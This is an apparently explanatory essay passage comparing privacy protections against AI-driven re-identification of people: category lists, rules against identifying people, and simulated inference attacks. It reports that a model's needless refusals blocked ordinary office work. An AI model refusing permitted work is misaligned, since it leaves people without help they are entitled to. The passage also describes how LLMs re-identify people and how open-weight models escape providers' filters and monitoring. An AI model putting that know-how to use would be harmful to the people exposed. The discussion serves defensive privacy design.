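A safeguard can only find out whether a text identifies someone by trying to identify them. If it succeeds, the charity has a record that connects an anonymous file to a name. The safeguard's searches may also have sent that name to an outside company, as happened in many of Wen and Li's tests. A model trained to guess traits in order to hide them can also be used just to guess them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge this, but note that stronger models are already available to anyone.

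A publisher can avoid some of this by running the attack on its own computers, keeping only the list of risky passages and deleting the rest. The checker also doesn't need to find the person's name. An estimate that the details fit fewer than, say, 20 people in the town is enough reason to withhold one of the details. The estimate will often be rough, but it is still better than having none.

Speed is harder to fix. The re-identification attempts in Li's experiment took about four minutes each. That is manageable for a publisher with 53 interviews, but too long for a chatbot to spend on each reply. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's local model takes 13.8 seconds for one round of attack and rewriting, and it has no access to the web.

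This kind of protection also conflicts with the most successful rule in Wen and Li's tests, the instruction not to identify anyone, because a publisher who wants to test an interview needs a model that will try to identify the person interviewed. None of the models that Li and colleagues used refused, which is alarming, but their defence depended on it. If companies trained their models always to refuse, careful publishers would lose this way of testing, while attackers could turn to a model without that training.

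### People with good reasons to link records

A rule against identifying people blocks a fraud investigator from checking whether two claimants are the same person, a journalist from finding out who runs an anonymous company, and a family from finding a missing brother. The loss of useful help can be large even in ordinary office work, as Claude 4.5's needless refusals showed in Ko and colleagues' test.

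Asking users for their reasons doesn't solve this, because a stalker can type the same sentence as a worried sister and the model can't tell them apart. Contextual integrity doesn't help either, because the model would have to take on trust both the user's purpose and their relationship to the person.

Somebody else can verify a purpose, though. An insurer can sign a contract, give access only to its fraud team and log each search, so its model doesn't have to judge every request from scratch. The permission can also be limited to matching claims within the insurer's own files, which is a much smaller power than tracing anyone on the web. A newspaper could have a similar arrangement, but a freelance journalist probably could not, and a system that trusts only institutions would favour large ones.

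When a family looks for a missing person, what the search reveals can matter more than the search itself, because some missing people have left to escape a relative. A tracing service can find the person, pass on a message and let them decide whether to reply, so the family never needs the address. A public chatbot cannot do this well, so it could reasonably refer the family to a tracing service.

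### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters, monitoring or system prompt. This seriously limits every rule that works by controlling the model, including rules against identifying people. In Wen and Li's tests of defences, the downloadable model Kimi K3 did as well as any other attacker.

Safeguards in commercial products may still be worth having. Most curious volunteers will use whichever chatbot is already on their phone, and a refusal may stop them. An attacker with a downloaded model still needs search engines, people-search sites and public registers, whose owners can limit automated queries.

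Defenders can use open-weight models too. When Li and colleagues ran AURA on downloadable Qwen models, it kept about 76% of the research content, slightly more than with GPT-4.1, and protected the speakers about equally well. A hospital or charity can therefore edit its texts without sending them to an AI company.

### Comparing and combining the rules

| | Category-based rules | Rules against identifying people | Inference-based protection |
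|---|---|---|---|
| What it must know | Which types of information are on the list | Whether a request or search is an attempt to identify someone | What recipients know or can look up, and how well they can combine it |
| What it misses | Unlisted details that few people share | Work split into ordinary steps, revealing descriptions without a name, and models run without the rule | Attackers who are more capable or better informed than the simulated one |
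| What it wrongly blocks | Published contact details, and names and places a reader needs | Fraud checks, journalism and searches for missing people | Useful content, including passages that led only to a wrong guess |
| How to audit it | Count the listed items that remain | Request identifications, then read the searches as well as the answers | Attack texts about people whose identities are known, and repeat with newer models |

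Rules based on sensitive data types are the easiest to audit, because anyone can count the phone numbers in a file, but they also miss the most ways to re-identify people. A test of inference-based protection depends on which attacker the auditor assumes, so two honest auditors could reach different results.

A company can combine these protections. A list can remove passport numbers and diagnoses quickly and cheaply, a rule against identifying people can cover requests that involve no listed data, and a simulated attack can test texts before they leave the company's control. Some designs already combine approaches. PrivacyChecker judges information flows but also accepts fixed rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) applies both of its methods to the US census, combining norms about who should receive the data with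 a mathematical limit on what the statistics reveal about each person.

The debt charity could filter account numbers and illnesses out of the model's answers, instruct the model not to help anyone identify a client, and limit volunteers to their own cases. Before publishing any case studies, it could run a simulated attack on them. The attack would be far too slow to run each time a volunteer asks a question, so for those questions the charity would have to rely on access limits and the model's judgement.

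How much each layer adds is uncertain, because Wen and Li tested their defences separately. If the defences worked independently, masking and the privacy instruction together would leave an average success rate of

62.0% × 21.6% ÷ 75.1% ≈ 18%

compared with 21.6% for the instruction alone. On this estimate, the list contributes fairly little against re-identification, and its main value is in withholding facts that are harmful in themselves. Replacing the masking with their learned removal of risky passages would bring the figure down to about 10%. Neither estimate applies to someone who runs a model without the instruction.
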